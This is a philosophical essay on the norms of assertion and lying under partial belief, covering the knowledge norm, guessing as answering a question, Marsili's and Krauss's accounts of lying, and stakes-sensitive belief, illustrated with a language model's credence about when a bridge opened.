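Duncan Pritchard objects that the standard for "certain" should be fairly high in every context. He imagines striding towards his parked car, knowing where it is, and says he would be unlikely to say yes if his wife asked whether he was certain. Vollet thinks "Yes, I'm fairly certain" would be a natural answer, and that it upholds the original claim. This is hard to be sure of, because "fairly certain" can also sound like a retreat from the claim, and "The car is over there, but I'm only fairly certain of it" seems no better than the other absurd sentences.

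### No line on the credence scale

The test c(p) ≥ t(w) needs a threshold for flat assertion, but no threshold fits the knowledge norm. Under that norm, a ticket-holder's friend who has credence 0.999 that the ticket lost may not flatly say that it lost. A driver who remembers parking on Mill Street might have a slightly lower credence that her car is there, since cars do get stolen, yet on most accounts of knowledge she may flatly say that it is. Any threshold low enough to permit the driver's assertion would also permit the friend's. A threshold of 1 wouldn't work either, because a person can be completely convinced of something false.

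On Williamson's theory, whatever a person knows has probability 1 given her evidence. But this probability measures how well the evidence supports the claim, and her confidence may differ from it. Vollet's certainty is also a matter of evidence. It comes in degrees, so his norm has a threshold, but that threshold is a degree of evidential support and changes with the conversation.

Suppose a language model knows nothing about a bridge except that it stands in a county where 99 of the 100 bridges opened before 1930. Its credence that this one did is 0.99. The best threshold in Olsson and Vallinder's ten-step simulations was about 0.92, so by that standard the model may say "it did". Under the knowledge norm it may not, because it doesn't know that the bridge did, just as someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it lost before seeing the result. It should say "it almost certainly did".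 A second model that got the same credence from a reliable history of the bridge may be entitled to the flat statement, if models can know things at all.

The usual ways of estimating a model's credence can't distinguish these two cases. Repeated answers, token probabilities and stated numbers could each give 0.99 for both models. A researcher who wanted to apply the knowledge norm would also have to find out what each model's confidence is based on.

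### The dispute over the evidence

Mandelkern and Dorst accept that belief is weak but think assertion is equally weak, and in much of their paper they argue against the three supports for the stronger view. Defenders of that view have replied on all three.

In an example from Mandelkern and Dorst, Miriam, who holds one of 2,000 tickets in a lottery, tells her friend Lucy that she entered it instead of saving for retirement. Lucy replies, "You're not going to win the lottery!" On the usual account of knowledge, Lucy can't know this, yet her reply seems reasonable. Miriam could object that Lucy doesn't know it, but that wouldn't show that Lucy was wrong to speak, because a determined listener can make the same objection to almost any assertion. If someone says where her car is, for example, the listener can ask whether thieves might have taken it.

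Lucy's remark seriously weakens the first support. Benton himself gives that support little weight, because some defenders of the knowledge norm don't share the intuition about lotteries. But Lucy's prediction still differs from "your ticket lost". Everyone knows that Lucy can't have seen the result of a draw that hasn't happened, whereas after the draw the same confident tone suggests that she has seen it. Mandelkern and Dorst can explain this, since they think speakers expect little certainty about the future and lower their standards accordingly. But one would also expect this difference if a flat assertion conveys knowledge except when the speaker obviously lacks it.

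Mandelkern and Dorst reply to the argument from "How do you know?" with another conversation about the takeaway. Mark asks what John will bring, and Liam says he doesn't know. When Mark presses him for what he thinks, Liam says "He'll get Indian". It would be absurd for Mark to ask how he knows. So the question doesn't suit every assertion, and Mandelkern and Dorst infer that assertion in general doesn't require knowledge.

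Defenders of the strong view have a good answer. Liam has just told Mark that he doesn't know, which is enough to make a question that assumes he does sound odd. That oddness is therefore weak evidence about conversations in which nobody has disclaimed knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst also observe that "Do you think that?" is a much ruder reply than "Are you sure?", and they suggest that it accuses the speaker of breaking the one real rule, which is to say what you believe. Defenders point out that "You don't know that!" is also rude, which is puzzling if speakers don't need to know what they say. On balance, this evidence favours the strong view, at least for ordinary conversation. Mandelkern and Dorst agree that in many settings people should say only what they know, so the disagreement is mainly about whether those settings are the normal case.

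Mandelkern and Dorst acknowledge that the absurd sentences are the best evidence for the strong view, and their reply is the most forceful part of the paper. A game show contestant is asked when the Seven Years' War began, says she doesn't know, and is told to guess. "The war started in 1760" is then a good answer. "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" is still absurd, although each half was acceptable when she said it separately. If the absurdity came from asserting what one doesn't know, the plain answer should be just as bad.

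One reply is that the contestant doesn't assert anything. Vollet says this about a similar quiz, in which Albert answers "1603" when asked what year Queen Elizabeth died and takes himself to be guessing. But if a guess, like an assertion, can't be followed by "but I don't know", a rule that governs only assertions doesn't explain why. Defenders of the strong view also question the example, because the people they have consulted prefer the contestant to say "My guess is that the war started in 1760". Both this preference and the opposite view rest on informal judgments, so neither should carry much weight.

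Mandelkern and Dorst have a further argument that doesn't depend on quizzes. "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't" is as absurd as any of the others. A rule about what a speaker needs could explain this only by requiring her to rule out the tiniest chance of error, and then almost nobody could assert anything. Vollet's flexible certainty explains why "but I'm not certain" sounds bad. It has more trouble with "but I'm not *absolutely* certain", because ordinary conversation doesn't call for absolute certainty. If he replied that the word "absolutely" raises the standard, the sentence should sound sensible, because the speaker would be certain by the original standard and uncertain by the higher one. Nobody hears it that way. I don't think any reply from defenders of the knowledge or certainty requirement answers this argument.

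Mandelkern and Dorst instead propose a rule they call Epistemic Posturing, which requires speakers to act as if they are absolutely certain of a claim while asserting it. The rule applies only during the assertion, so the contestant can add, in a new sentence, that 1760 is only her best guess. They admit that they don't know why such a rule would exist and that, for now, it is only a compact description of the pattern. Defenders of the strong view object that acting certain gives a listener no reason to trust what she hears, so some other rule must keep assertions reliable, and that rule would have to require knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst think a rule requiring belief is enough, and they argue for it from how people ask for assertions and report them.

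The knowledge norm is therefore hard to defend as a rule without exceptions, since its defenders have to reclassify or excuse what Lucy, Liam and the contestant say. A weaker claim, that a flat assertion implies that the speaker knows unless the setting cancels that implication, fits nearly all of the same conversations.

### Whether any of this concerns sincerity

The knowledge norm is a rule about warrant, so a speaker can break it and still be sincere, like the man who didn't know that thieves had taken his cat. A speaker may also be able to satisfy the norm without being sincere. The philosopher Colin Radford, who invented the case of Albert, thought that Albert knows the date because he answers reliably, even though he has no confidence in his answer. If Radford is right, Albert satisfies the norm when he says "1603" without believing it.

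Vollet's norm also concerns warrant. He imagines a man who reads his guru's book and becomes completely convinced that he is a cabbage. If subjective certainty were enough, the man could properly assert "I am a cabbage". Vollet rejects that result, so he requires certainty on the evidence. But the man is sincere, because he says what he thinks. His fault lies in how he formed the belief.

A version of the view that does concern sincerity starts from what a speaker conveys about herself. Benton holds that anyone who asserts a claim represents herself as knowing it. Van Elswyk, in *Hedging in discourse*, makes this the default signal of a plain declarative sentence, and says that a confidence word overrides it with a weaker one. If that is right, a speaker who doesn't think she knows gives a false picture of her own mind when she speaks flatly. The test becomes:

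**"it is so" is sincere only if the speaker takes herself to know that it is so**

The man with the cat passes this test, and so does the man who believes he is a cabbage, provided he thinks he knows it. The woman who believes that the train will be late fails if she realises that she has only a hunch, although she would pass a test that required only belief. The friend of the ticket-holder also fails if she realises that her only evidence is the odds.

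This test depends on listeners taking the signal seriously. If Epistemic Posturing is the full explanation, everyone understands that the speaker is only posing as certain, so being less than certain doesn't make her insincere. A case in Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* makes it harder to decide whether listeners take the signal seriously. The biologist Greger Larson and his co-authors wrote in 2016 that their findings "reveal" a dual origin of domestic dogs. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said that, if he was being bold, he would say 7 out of 10. Few people would accuse him of insincerity. Perhaps scientists read one another's conclusions as positions to defend, so that a research paper cancels the signal as a quiz does. Defenders of the test would then have to specify which settings cancel it, since otherwise they could excuse any problem case by calling its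 setting special.

The case is clearer when a member of the public asks a factual question. She has not invited a guess or joined a debate, so she has little reason to discount a plain answer. The wording also affects what she may conclude. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a confidence word changes the attitude a listener is entitled to form and reduces the speaker's responsibility for the claim.

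### The bridge again

On this view, a model with credence 0.72 that the bridge opened before 1930 shouldn't say "it did". A 28% chance of error is too large for knowledge on any usual account, or for certainty by the standards of ordinary conversation. On the sincerity version, the flat answer would also present the model as knowing something that, by its own estimate, could easily be false. This verdict is more stable than the one on "likely", because it doesn't change if rewording the question moves the credence to 0.64 or 0.80.

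"It likely did" and "it almost certainly did" both avoid claiming knowledge, so neither breaks the knowledge norm, and choosing between them requires a threshold from somewhere else. The norm is also relevant to speakers who hedge what they know. Benton notes that "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know this" sounds bizarre, which suggests that they shouldn't. A model that did know when the bridge opened should therefore say "it did" without "likely".

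## The view that better than even is enough

The knowledge norm forbids a model with credence 0.72 to say flatly that the bridge opened before 1930, but some philosophers would allow it. Mandelkern and Dorst think that a speaker may assert whatever she believes, and that belief often requires only modest credence. On their view, a speaker answering a yes-or-no question need only find her answer more likely than the alternative. Marsili draws a similar line for lying, holding that a speaker lies only when she thinks that what she says is more likely false than true. Someone could accept this view of lying and still think that a good speaker should be much surer before she speaks flatly.

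### What people say without being sure

Mandelkern and Dorst's positive case starts from ordinary remarks. One is Liam's answer about the takeaway, which he gives at a credence of 0.55. In another example, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. When Lucy asks Jill who she thinks will win, Jill says, "It'll be Claire. She bought 500 tickets!", though her credence in that is only 0.25. Mandelkern and Dorst find her answer acceptable, but they know that some people don't. They would be content to persuade those people that a speaker may assert something at a credence well below 1, even if not below one half.

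They also use the preface paradox to support their view. Suppose 98 people have accepted invitations to the Met Gala, and each has an independent 1% chance of not coming. The probability that all of them will come is about 37%. Yet if someone asks how many guests there will be, "Ninety-eight" is a good answer.

Most of these examples are about the future, where nobody expects certainty. Mandelkern and Dorst also offer a few about the past. After the polls close in a mayoral primary, but before officials count the votes, people may argue over who won as flatly as they had argued over who would win. A parent may tell a child that a meteor killed the dinosaurs and heated the atmosphere to hundreds of degrees. These cases are less persuasive, because everyone arguing about the primary knows that nobody has seen the result, and a parent may reasonably claim to know about the meteor. The view needs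 a case in which the speaker has only a modest credence but the listener could easily suppose that the speaker knows, and those are the cases where a flat answer is least comfortable.

Another argument is that "What do you think happened in the race?" is a normal way to get someone to say "Joe won". "What are you certain of about the election?" is an odd question, and its answers would be dull, such as that the election took place. If speakers could assert only what they were certain of, the odd question should be the natural one. An opponent might say that "Joe won" is short for "I think Joe won". Mandelkern and Dorst have a good reply, which is that people can say "I think Joe won, but I don't know" but not "Joe won, but I don't know". Also, nobody who asks what Mark thinks will happen hears the reply "Joe will win" as short for "Mark thinks Joe will win".

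They also argue from reports of assertions. Mark calls Liam, who tells him that John will bring Indian food. If a friend asks what Liam said, Mark can reply that Liam thinks John will bring Indian food. It would be strange for Mark to say, on that evidence alone, that Liam is certain of it or takes himself to know it. But if assertion required certainty, anyone who assumed Liam was following that rule could infer that he was certain.

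This argument again relies on a prediction. If Liam had instead said "John has brought Indian", Mark could naturally report that Liam knows what is for dinner. Listeners can infer belief from nearly any flat assertion, but they seem to infer knowledge only when the speaker could easily have it. That pattern also fits the weaker claim that a flat assertion implies knowledge unless the setting cancels the implication. The ordinary remarks therefore show that modest credence is sometimes enough, but not that it is the general standard.

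### Accuracy against informativeness

Mandelkern and Dorst favour an explanation from William James for why a rational speaker would say something she gives a 25% chance. James observed that people want to avoid error but also want to have substantial opinions. "John will bring something for dinner" is almost sure to be true but useless to someone choosing a wine, while "He'll bring Indian" is riskier but more helpful.

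Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, put this trade-off into a formula. A question has a set of complete answers, of which exactly one is true. For any answer p that a speaker might give, P(p) is her credence in it, and Q(p) is the share of the complete answers that it rules out. The number J, which is at least 1, measures how much she values an informative answer. A false answer is worth 0 and a true one is worth J raised to the power Q(p), so the expected value of giving the answer p is

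**P(p) × J^Q(p)**

and she should give the answer for which this is highest. When J is 1, informativeness counts for nothing and the safest answer wins. As J rises, narrower answers do better.

Their main example is Latif, who must choose between four law schools. Among earlier applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" rules out three of the four complete answers, so with J = 5 it scores 0.38 × 5^0.75, or 1.27. "Yale or Harvard" rules out two of the four and scores 0.68 × 5^0.5, or 1.52. These are the scores of the leading answers for four values of J:

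| Answer | Credence | Share ruled out | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 0.88 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Yale" becomes the best answer once J passes 10.25, although it is probably false. "Not Yale", meaning "Harvard, Stanford or NYU", has a probability of 62% but is never the best answer, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as many schools and is more likely. The formula explains why "Yale" is a natural guess and "not Yale" an odd one, and no rule based only on credence could explain this.

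Under the formula, a speaker should never answer a yes-or-no question with a credence below 0.5. "Yes" and "no" each rule out half of the possibilities, so the more probable one always scores higher. But "yes" must also beat the empty answer "either it did or it didn't", which always scores 1, and it does so only when the speaker's credence is above 1/√J. With J = 2 that is about 0.71, so a model with credence 0.72 may say that the bridge opened before 1930, and a model with credence 0.64 should not. The minimum falls to 0.5 when J reaches 4, which means that a correct yes or no is worth twice as much as a true but empty answer. "Better than even" is therefore enough only for speakers who value informativeness fairly highly.

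Dorst and Mandelkern apply the idea to conversation with the rule "Say Your Guess", under which a speaker should communicate her best guess about the question under discussion. The general idea doesn't depend on their formula. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, start from the same trade-off but don't use expected values of this kind.

The formula is less useful for testing a particular speaker. Dorst and Mandelkern don't intend it to predict what a given person will guess, and they think her J can change from one question to the next. To judge whether a flat answer at 0.6 was proper, we therefore need to know how much the speaker valued informativeness when she gave it. If nobody can find that out independently, she can defend almost any better-than-even answer afterwards by saying she wanted to be helpful.

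### Thinking as answering the question at hand

The account of belief behind this view comes from Holguín's *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022), which proposes that to think something is to give it as one's answer, or guess, to the question at hand. The guess is rational if it leaves out no answer that is at least as likely as one it includes. Someone with credences of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 that each of four horses will win may think that the first will win, or only that the first or second will, but she may not settle on "the first or the third".

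When there are many possible answers, a person can reasonably say "I think" with very low credence. Holguín imagines a lottery with 100 tickets, in which one person holds 48 and 52 others hold one each. "I think the person with 48 will win" is reasonable at a credence of 0.48. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the favourite might hold ten and 990 others one each. The favourite then has only a 1% chance, ten times anyone else's, and Holguín thinks that a person may still say "I think the favourite will win", though she may also say that she has no idea.

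This challenges the test c(p) ≥ t(w) more deeply than a low threshold would. Suppose one expert gives horses A, B and C chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and another gives them 45%, 50% and 5%. Someone who trusts the first expert may think that A will win. Someone who trusts the second may not, despite being more confident in A. No minimum credence for "A will win" can produce both verdicts, because they also depend on the other horses' chances.

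Holguín applies this account only to thinking. He holds that assertion requires more evidence, so a person with one of 100 lottery tickets may think that she will lose but can't properly assert it. Mandelkern and Dorst also apply the account to flat statements.

That extension could lead a model to give contradictory flat answers without changing its credences. Suppose the model again gives 0.28 to the bridge having opened in the 1930s and 0.24 to each of the three decades before. If a user asks whether the bridge opened before 1930, the best answer is "it did", at 0.72. If another user asks in which decade it opened, the most likely answer is "the 1930s", at 0.28, and under the formula, the model should say so flatly when J is above about 12.

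Holguín discusses a similar case, in which a spy has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance of being in each of three German cities. "London" is a good answer to "Which city?" and "Germany" to "Which country?" Holguín explains this by arguing that the meaning of "think" shifts with the question, though he accepts that giving both answers together sounds absurd. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) presents this kind of clash as an open problem, since a rational inquirer's guesses ought to cohere, and denies that a familiar appeal to shifting context solves it. The problem is worse for speech than for thought, because listeners often pass on an answer without the question that prompted it. Someone who hears only "it opened in the 1930s" cannot tell that it was the best of four poor options.

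### When a flat statement is a lie

Philosophers usually define a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. It is unclear how that definition applies when the speaker has an intermediate credence. Suppose George has a credence of 0.25 that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, but tells a journalist that it does. He doesn't fully believe that his statement is false, but he seems to be lying.

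Thomas Carson suggested two ways to repair the definition. On the stricter version, a speaker lies if she believes her assertion to be false or probably false. If "probably" means 0.75, this excuses someone who is 60% sure that her statement is false. On the looser version, she lies if she doesn't believe her assertion to be true. This also covers a politician who has no idea whether his claim is true and says it because it suits the occasion. Following Harry Frankfurt, philosophers call that bullshit, and Marsili thinks it is misleading rather than a lie. His own condition falls between Carson's two:

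**An assertion is a lie when the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true**

On Marsili's view, a speaker who flatly asserts p is lying only if her credence in p is below 0.5, so at exactly 0.5 she is not lying. He accepts that there may be no sharp boundary, because people's judgments about whether someone lied become clearer as her credence moves away from even odds.

In *Lying, Risk and Accuracy* (2017), Sam Krauss objects that this condition leaves out the damage that lies do. He proposes that a speaker lies only if she expects her statement to make a trusting listener's credence less accurate, judged by her own credence. Krauss imagines a speaker with credence 0.51 in a claim and a listener with credence 0.5. When she asserts the claim, the listener's credence rises to 0.8. Judged by her credence, the listener's error has grown from 0.01 to 0.29. Krauss thinks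 that she deserves the same kind of blame as a liar, even though she thought her statement slightly more likely true than false.

On his condition, whether a listener ends up worse off depends on how much the listener trusts the speaker. Suppose a user has credence 0.5 that the bridge opened before 1930, and a model with credence 0.72 says that it did. If the user moves to 0.9, the gap between their credences shrinks from 0.22 to 0.18, and the user is better off. If the user becomes certain, the gap grows to 0.28. In general, a listener who moves towards the claim ends up worse off when the speaker's credence is below the midpoint of the listener's old and new credences.

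Marsili's *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* answers with a counterexample adapted from Benton. Kermit is certain that there are cookies in a jar, but tells Elmo that there are none. Elmo was already certain that there were none, so Kermit can't make Elmo's credence any less accurate. Kermit has obviously lied, but Krauss's condition implies that he hasn't. Marsili concludes that the condition can't identify what is wrong with lying either, because it misses some lies. He finds intuitions about a speaker with 0.51 credence in what she says too unclear to decide between the two conditions. If a verdict were required, he thinks, her being slightly more confident than not that it is true would count against calling her a liar.

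He still keeps part of Krauss's idea. Every lie breaks a norm of sincerity, and the less the speaker believes her statement, the more serious the breach. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and the blame for that grows with the error the speaker expects to cause in the listener's beliefs.

These two faults needn't increase together. *Lying, More or Less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2021) simulated a rational learner who estimated a coin's bias by watching the tosses and listening to a liar's misleading predictions about them. The simulations varied the severity of the lies and the learner's trust in the liar, and measured the damage to the learner's beliefs. In the longer run, partial lies did more damage than outright lies. A likely reason is that an outright liar is easier to catch, since his predictions soon fail to match the tosses. The paper offers the result as a hypothesis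 to test on people, and the constant feedback from a coin makes liars easier to catch. Still, the result counts against assuming that a speaker who half believes what she says does less harm than one who doesn't believe it at all.

### "Probably" and "certainly"

Marsili's condition has to change when the speaker adds a confidence word. He compares the speaker's credence with the degree of belief that her words express, and counts an assertion as insincere if the gap is significant. A strengthening word therefore raises the credence she needs to be sincere, and a softening word lowers it. At credence 0.5, for instance, "maybe" is accurate but "probably" overstates her confidence. Marsili doesn't specify how large a gap counts as significant, so his account puts the thresholds in order without giving their values.

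A softening word also reduces the speaker's commitment, so she sometimes isn't lying even when she uses it insincerely. If she is certain that Plato won't quit smoking tomorrow but says that perhaps he will, she misleads her listener. In Marsili's view she isn't lying, because she hasn't asserted that he will quit.

The account assumes that confidence words express a state of mind without describing it. Someone might instead read "certainly p" as the claim "I am certain that p". A speaker with credence 0.9 would then be telling an outright lie, since she knows she isn't certain. Marsili finds this counterintuitive, though he allows that people sometimes use the words this way. The choice matters when a model with credence 0.72 says "it almost certainly did". If the phrase describes the model's state of mind, and the model is aware of its own doubts, it lies about itself, whereas if the phrase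 only expresses confidence, the model overstates how sure it is.

### The degree of a lie

Jung measures a lie as the degree of the assertion minus the degree of the belief. To apply this measure to the answers about the bridge, we can give a flat assertion degree 1 and the two confidence words the midpoints of Kent's ranges, 0.93 for "almost certainly" and 0.75 for "likely". The table shows the results for a credence of 0.72 and for the other credences that rewording the question might produce.

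| Answer | Degree of assertion | Credence 0.72 | Credence 0.64 | Credence 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It did" | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| "It almost certainly did" | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| "It likely did" | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.05 |

At a credence of 0.72, "it likely did" is almost exactly right, and the two stronger answers both overstate by a fair amount. The negative number at 0.80 marks an understatement. The results also depend on the scale. With the midpoints of ICD 203's ranges, 0.97 for "almost certainly" and 0.675 for "likely", the degree of overstatement at 0.72 rises to 0.25 for "almost certainly" and falls to about −0.05 for "likely".

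None of the three answers is a lie on Marsili's account, since at each of these credences the model thinks the bridge probably opened before 1930. The two approaches are easy to reconcile for flat assertions. A credence below 0.5 corresponds to a degree above 0.5, so one could call flat statements lies only when the degree is above 0.5 and treat smaller degrees as exaggeration.

Confidence words make this harder. A model that says "it did" with credence 0.72 has a degree of 0.28, and so does a model that says "it likely did" with credence 0.47. But the first model's credence that the bridge opened before 1930 is above even, and the second's is below. Subtraction treats them alike, although only the second points the user toward the answer it finds less probable. A measure of lying arguably should give that difference some weight, as Marsili's condition does for flat statements.

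### Misleading without lying

The most serious objection to a threshold of 0.5 concerns speakers barely above it. Suppose the model's credence that the bridge opened before 1930 is only 0.55, and it says "it did". According to Marsili, it hasn't lied. If it gives informativeness enough weight, with J above about 3.3, the formula even makes the flat statement its best answer. But a user with no other information will probably treat the matter as settled. If the model is calibrated and answers 100 such questions flatly, about 45 of its answers will be false. The user can't distinguish them from flat answers given at 0.99.

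The usual reply is that misleading someone is a different fault from lying. Marsili calls George's flat claim at 0.75 "perhaps misleading", and the model at 0.55 misrepresents its confidence by more. The reply is convincing as a point about the word "lie". Saying what you think is true with too much confidence is different from saying what you think is false, and listeners have reason to care which a speaker is doing.

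The flat answer may still have been insincere, because a speaker with a credence of 0.55 leans towards the claim but is nowhere near as sure as she may sound. Mandelkern and Dorst can answer that a flat assertion expresses only belief, so the listener shouldn't infer more and can always ask "Are you sure?" But they also accept that "I think it did" implies that the speaker doesn't know, while "it did" leaves open that she does. A speaker who knows that she doesn't know, and who chooses the flat form when someone is relying on her, withholds a warning she could have given by adding "I think".

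Treating misleading as a separate fault also leaves open how confident a speaker must be to avoid it. Krauss's idea gives a rough answer, even if it fails as a definition of lying. A user who starts at even odds and takes a flat answer as certain ends up worse off whenever the speaker's credence is below 0.75, the midpoint between 0.5 and 1. If the user moves only to 0.9, the threshold is 0.70. A model with a credence of 0.72 falls between these thresholds, so whether its "it did" misleads the user depends on how much the user trusts it. At 0.55, the flat answer leaves the user worse off in both cases.

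## The view that the threshold moves with the stakes and the question

On Krauss's account, the credence needed for a harmless flat answer depends on how far the listener trusts the speaker. Other philosophers think the threshold for belief itself varies, and that the threshold for saying "it is so" varies with it. They think a speaker needs higher credence when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when someone raises a new way the claim could be false.

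Moss (2019), in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, discusses an example from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. A woman's partner asks whether the salad she bought has nuts in it. She says no, and puts the nutty taste down to the beans. The partner then suggests packing it for their child's lunch, and she decides to check, because another child at the preschool might have an allergy. She has learned nothing new about the salad, but Weatherson holds that she stopped believing it was nut-free because more now depends on her being right.

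A movable threshold is attractive partly because, as Jackson points out, anyone who fixes the threshold between 0.5 and 1 has to find a value that doesn't look arbitrary.

### What changes when the lunch box comes up

Suppose the woman is 97% sure that the salad is nut-free. Weatherson, Dorit Ganson, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath think that her credence stays at 0.97 while the threshold for belief rises with the stakes. In one of Weatherson's formulations, she believes something only if her credence is high enough to make any bet she actually faces on it a good one. At 0.97, eating the salad herself is a good bet, but packing it for a room full of small children isn't, so she no longer believes that it is nut-free when she has to decide whether to pack it.

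Clarke, in *Assertion, Belief, and Context*, explains such changes by the possibilities a person takes seriously. On his account, she believes a claim when she rules out every possibility she takes seriously on which it is false. At the table, nobody is thinking about a shop that has changed its recipe, so the woman has nothing left to rule out. With the lunch box, she takes that possibility seriously and can't rule it out, so she no longer believes the claim. In an earlier paper he argued that credence also depends on which possibilities a person takes seriously. She divides her credence only among those possibilities, so believing a claim always means having credence 1 in it, and each new possibility can lower that credence.

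On Moss's view, the woman's credence stays the same and what her words convey changes. "This salad is nut-free" is loose talk for "it is close enough to certain that this salad is nut-free", and the standard for "close enough" is higher for a preschool than for a curious partner.

In *Credal sensitivism*, Gao sorts such theories by whether belief requires credence 1 and whether credence varies with context. Weatherson and Ganson answer no to both, and Clarke answers yes to both. Gao defends a third option, in which the threshold is below 1 but higher stakes lower credence. In Gao's example, credence drops from 0.98 to 0.90, below the threshold of 0.95.

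| Account | Credence that belief requires | Her credence once lunch comes up | Why she no longer says "it's nut-free" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weatherson, Ganson, Fantl and McGrath | below 1, and higher at higher stakes | stays at 0.97 | the threshold has risen past 0.97 |
| Clarke | always 1 | falls from 1 to something lower | a possibility she had ignored is now in play |
| Gao | below 1, such as 0.95 | falls, for instance from 0.98 to 0.90 | her credence has dropped below the threshold |
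| Moss | close enough to 1 for the purpose, with no general number | stays at 0.97 | the sentence would now convey more confidence than she has |

The choice between Gao's view and the moving-threshold account affects how to read an experiment. Suppose a model says it is 98% sure of a claim when asked casually, but 90% sure when warned that a life depends on the answer. For Gao, that may be a real fall in credence. On the moving-threshold account, the number should stay at 98%, and the warning should change only how readily the model states the claim without hedging.

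### Credence 1 and the giant lizard

Credence 1 in a claim sounds reckless, because anyone who has it should accept a bet on the claim at any odds. Clarke and Daniel Greco reply that offering someone a bet changes the context. A person may be certain over breakfast that her car is outside, but being asked to bet her house against a penny makes her think of thieves. She now considers theft possible, so her credence falls below 1 and she can sensibly refuse.

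Gao thinks that this reply doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes keep a belief while giving a little credence to a way it could be false. An example from the literature is that the matter in a person's car has spontaneously rearranged itself into a giant lizard. The owner may grant, if pressed, that the chance is not quite zero and still believe that she has a car. On the credence-one view, granting this should end her belief. It is also hard to explain, on this view, why people hold some beliefs more firmly than others, since every belief has credence 1 in its own context, or how unconscious people have beliefs.

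These objections apply more strongly to a model than to the car's owner. A model with a credence of 0.28 that the bridge opened in 1930 or later is not ignoring that possibility. So if belief means credence 1 over the possibilities under consideration, the model doesn't believe that the bridge opened before 1930, however little depends on the answer.

### An argument from sincerity

Clarke argues for stakes-sensitive belief from what it takes to speak sincerely, whereas most of its defenders argue from how people act. This makes his case the most direct one for a varying sincerity threshold. He starts from what he calls a platitude, that an assertion is sincere exactly when the speaker believes what she asserts, and then asks what the speaker is trying to get her listeners to conclude.

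Amanda and her friends are looking at a large gull in a garden. She thinks only two kinds are likely so far inland, the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull, and that her friends think so too. Saying "It's a black-backed gull" is then enough to tell them it's a lesser one. Nearer the sea, it could also be a great black-backed gull, and she can tell the two black-backed gulls apart only by their legs, which she can't see. The same sentence would then leave both open. So what she means her friends to conclude depends on which kinds everyone has already ruled out.

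What a speaker asserts doesn't depend on the question under discussion. Clarke shows this with the example of Hugh, who has glimpsed a headline saying that Firefly won an election in Freedonia. Hugh asserts that Firefly won whether he tells people who think the election was for president or people who think it was for prime minister.

1. An assertion is sincere exactly when the speaker believes what she asserts.
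2. It is also sincere exactly when her beliefs match what she means her listeners to conclude.
3. What she means them to conclude depends on which possibilities she thinks the conversation has already excluded.
4. What she asserts doesn't depend on that.
5. So whether she believes what she asserts depends on which possibilities she thinks the conversation has excluded.

Amanda's case alone doesn't establish this conclusion. She could steadily believe both that the gull is black-backed and that great black-backed gulls don't come this far inland, and be sincere because she holds both beliefs.

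Clarke's other case is harder to explain away. Moe must pay money into his bank before a large cheque goes through on Monday. He knows that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, but worries that it may have changed its hours. He asks Curly, who was at the bank that same Saturday and doesn't know about this worry. Curly says, "Yes, they're open Saturdays." Clarke takes this to be sincere, although Curly has never considered whether the hours have changed recently and has no opinion about it. Curly believes what he says if belief only requires ruling out the possibilities he takes to be relevant, but not if it requires ruling out every way of being wrong.

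That is a good argument against anyone who thinks that belief requires certainty and never varies. It is weaker against the Lockean thesis. A Lockean can say that Curly would find a change of hours within two weeks very unlikely if he thought about it, so his credence is above a fixed threshold such as 0.95 and he is sincere for that reason. Clarke's argument also concerns possibilities, and stakes matter in it only because people tend to think of ways they might be wrong when a mistake would be serious.

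### Flat statements as loose talk

If someone says that Jones arrived at the party at 3:00, and she arrived at 2:58, few people would object, though they might if they were setting their watches by it. Moss argues that "Jones smokes" is loose in the same way. In ordinary talk it conveys that this is fairly close to certain, so the speaker may have some doubt. Adding "absolutely" or "it's certain that" makes the statement stricter, as "exactly" and "on the dot" do for a statement about the time.

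This helps with a sentence that was a problem for the certainty norm, "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't." Moss compares such sentences to "It's 3:00 and it's 3:01." A precise remark tends to raise the standard for the loose remark beside it, and the two then conflict. Either half can be acceptable alone, as Mandelkern and Dorst also found with the contestant who guessed 1760.

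Moss admits exceptions, such as "That space is empty, but it's not a vacuum" and "I believe it will rain this afternoon, but I'm not sure that it will." In her view, speakers stress the contrasting words, which lets the standard shift partway through the sentence. An opponent can ask why stress doesn't also make "It will rain, but I'm not sure that it will" acceptable. Perhaps the reason is that "It will rain" contains no word like "believe" to contrast with "sure". Moss's explanation is looser than a rule, but it accounts for more of the evidence than the rules do.

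Moss also denies that any threshold, even one that moves, captures how close to certainty is close enough. "The train will arrive in thirty seconds" can describe a train that takes 30.6 seconds, though the nearest second is 31. Listeners don't apply a simple margin of error to "thirty", and she doesn't expect them to apply one to "Jones smokes". A flat statement usually needs a credence above 0.5, so that it is at least rounded to the nearer certainty. But if Smith guesses that a jar holds 354 jellybeans, people can say he believes there are 354, though he would give that exact number a small chance. He need only find 354 likelier than any other number, much as Holguín says of guesses. So the threshold depends on the question as well as the stakes.

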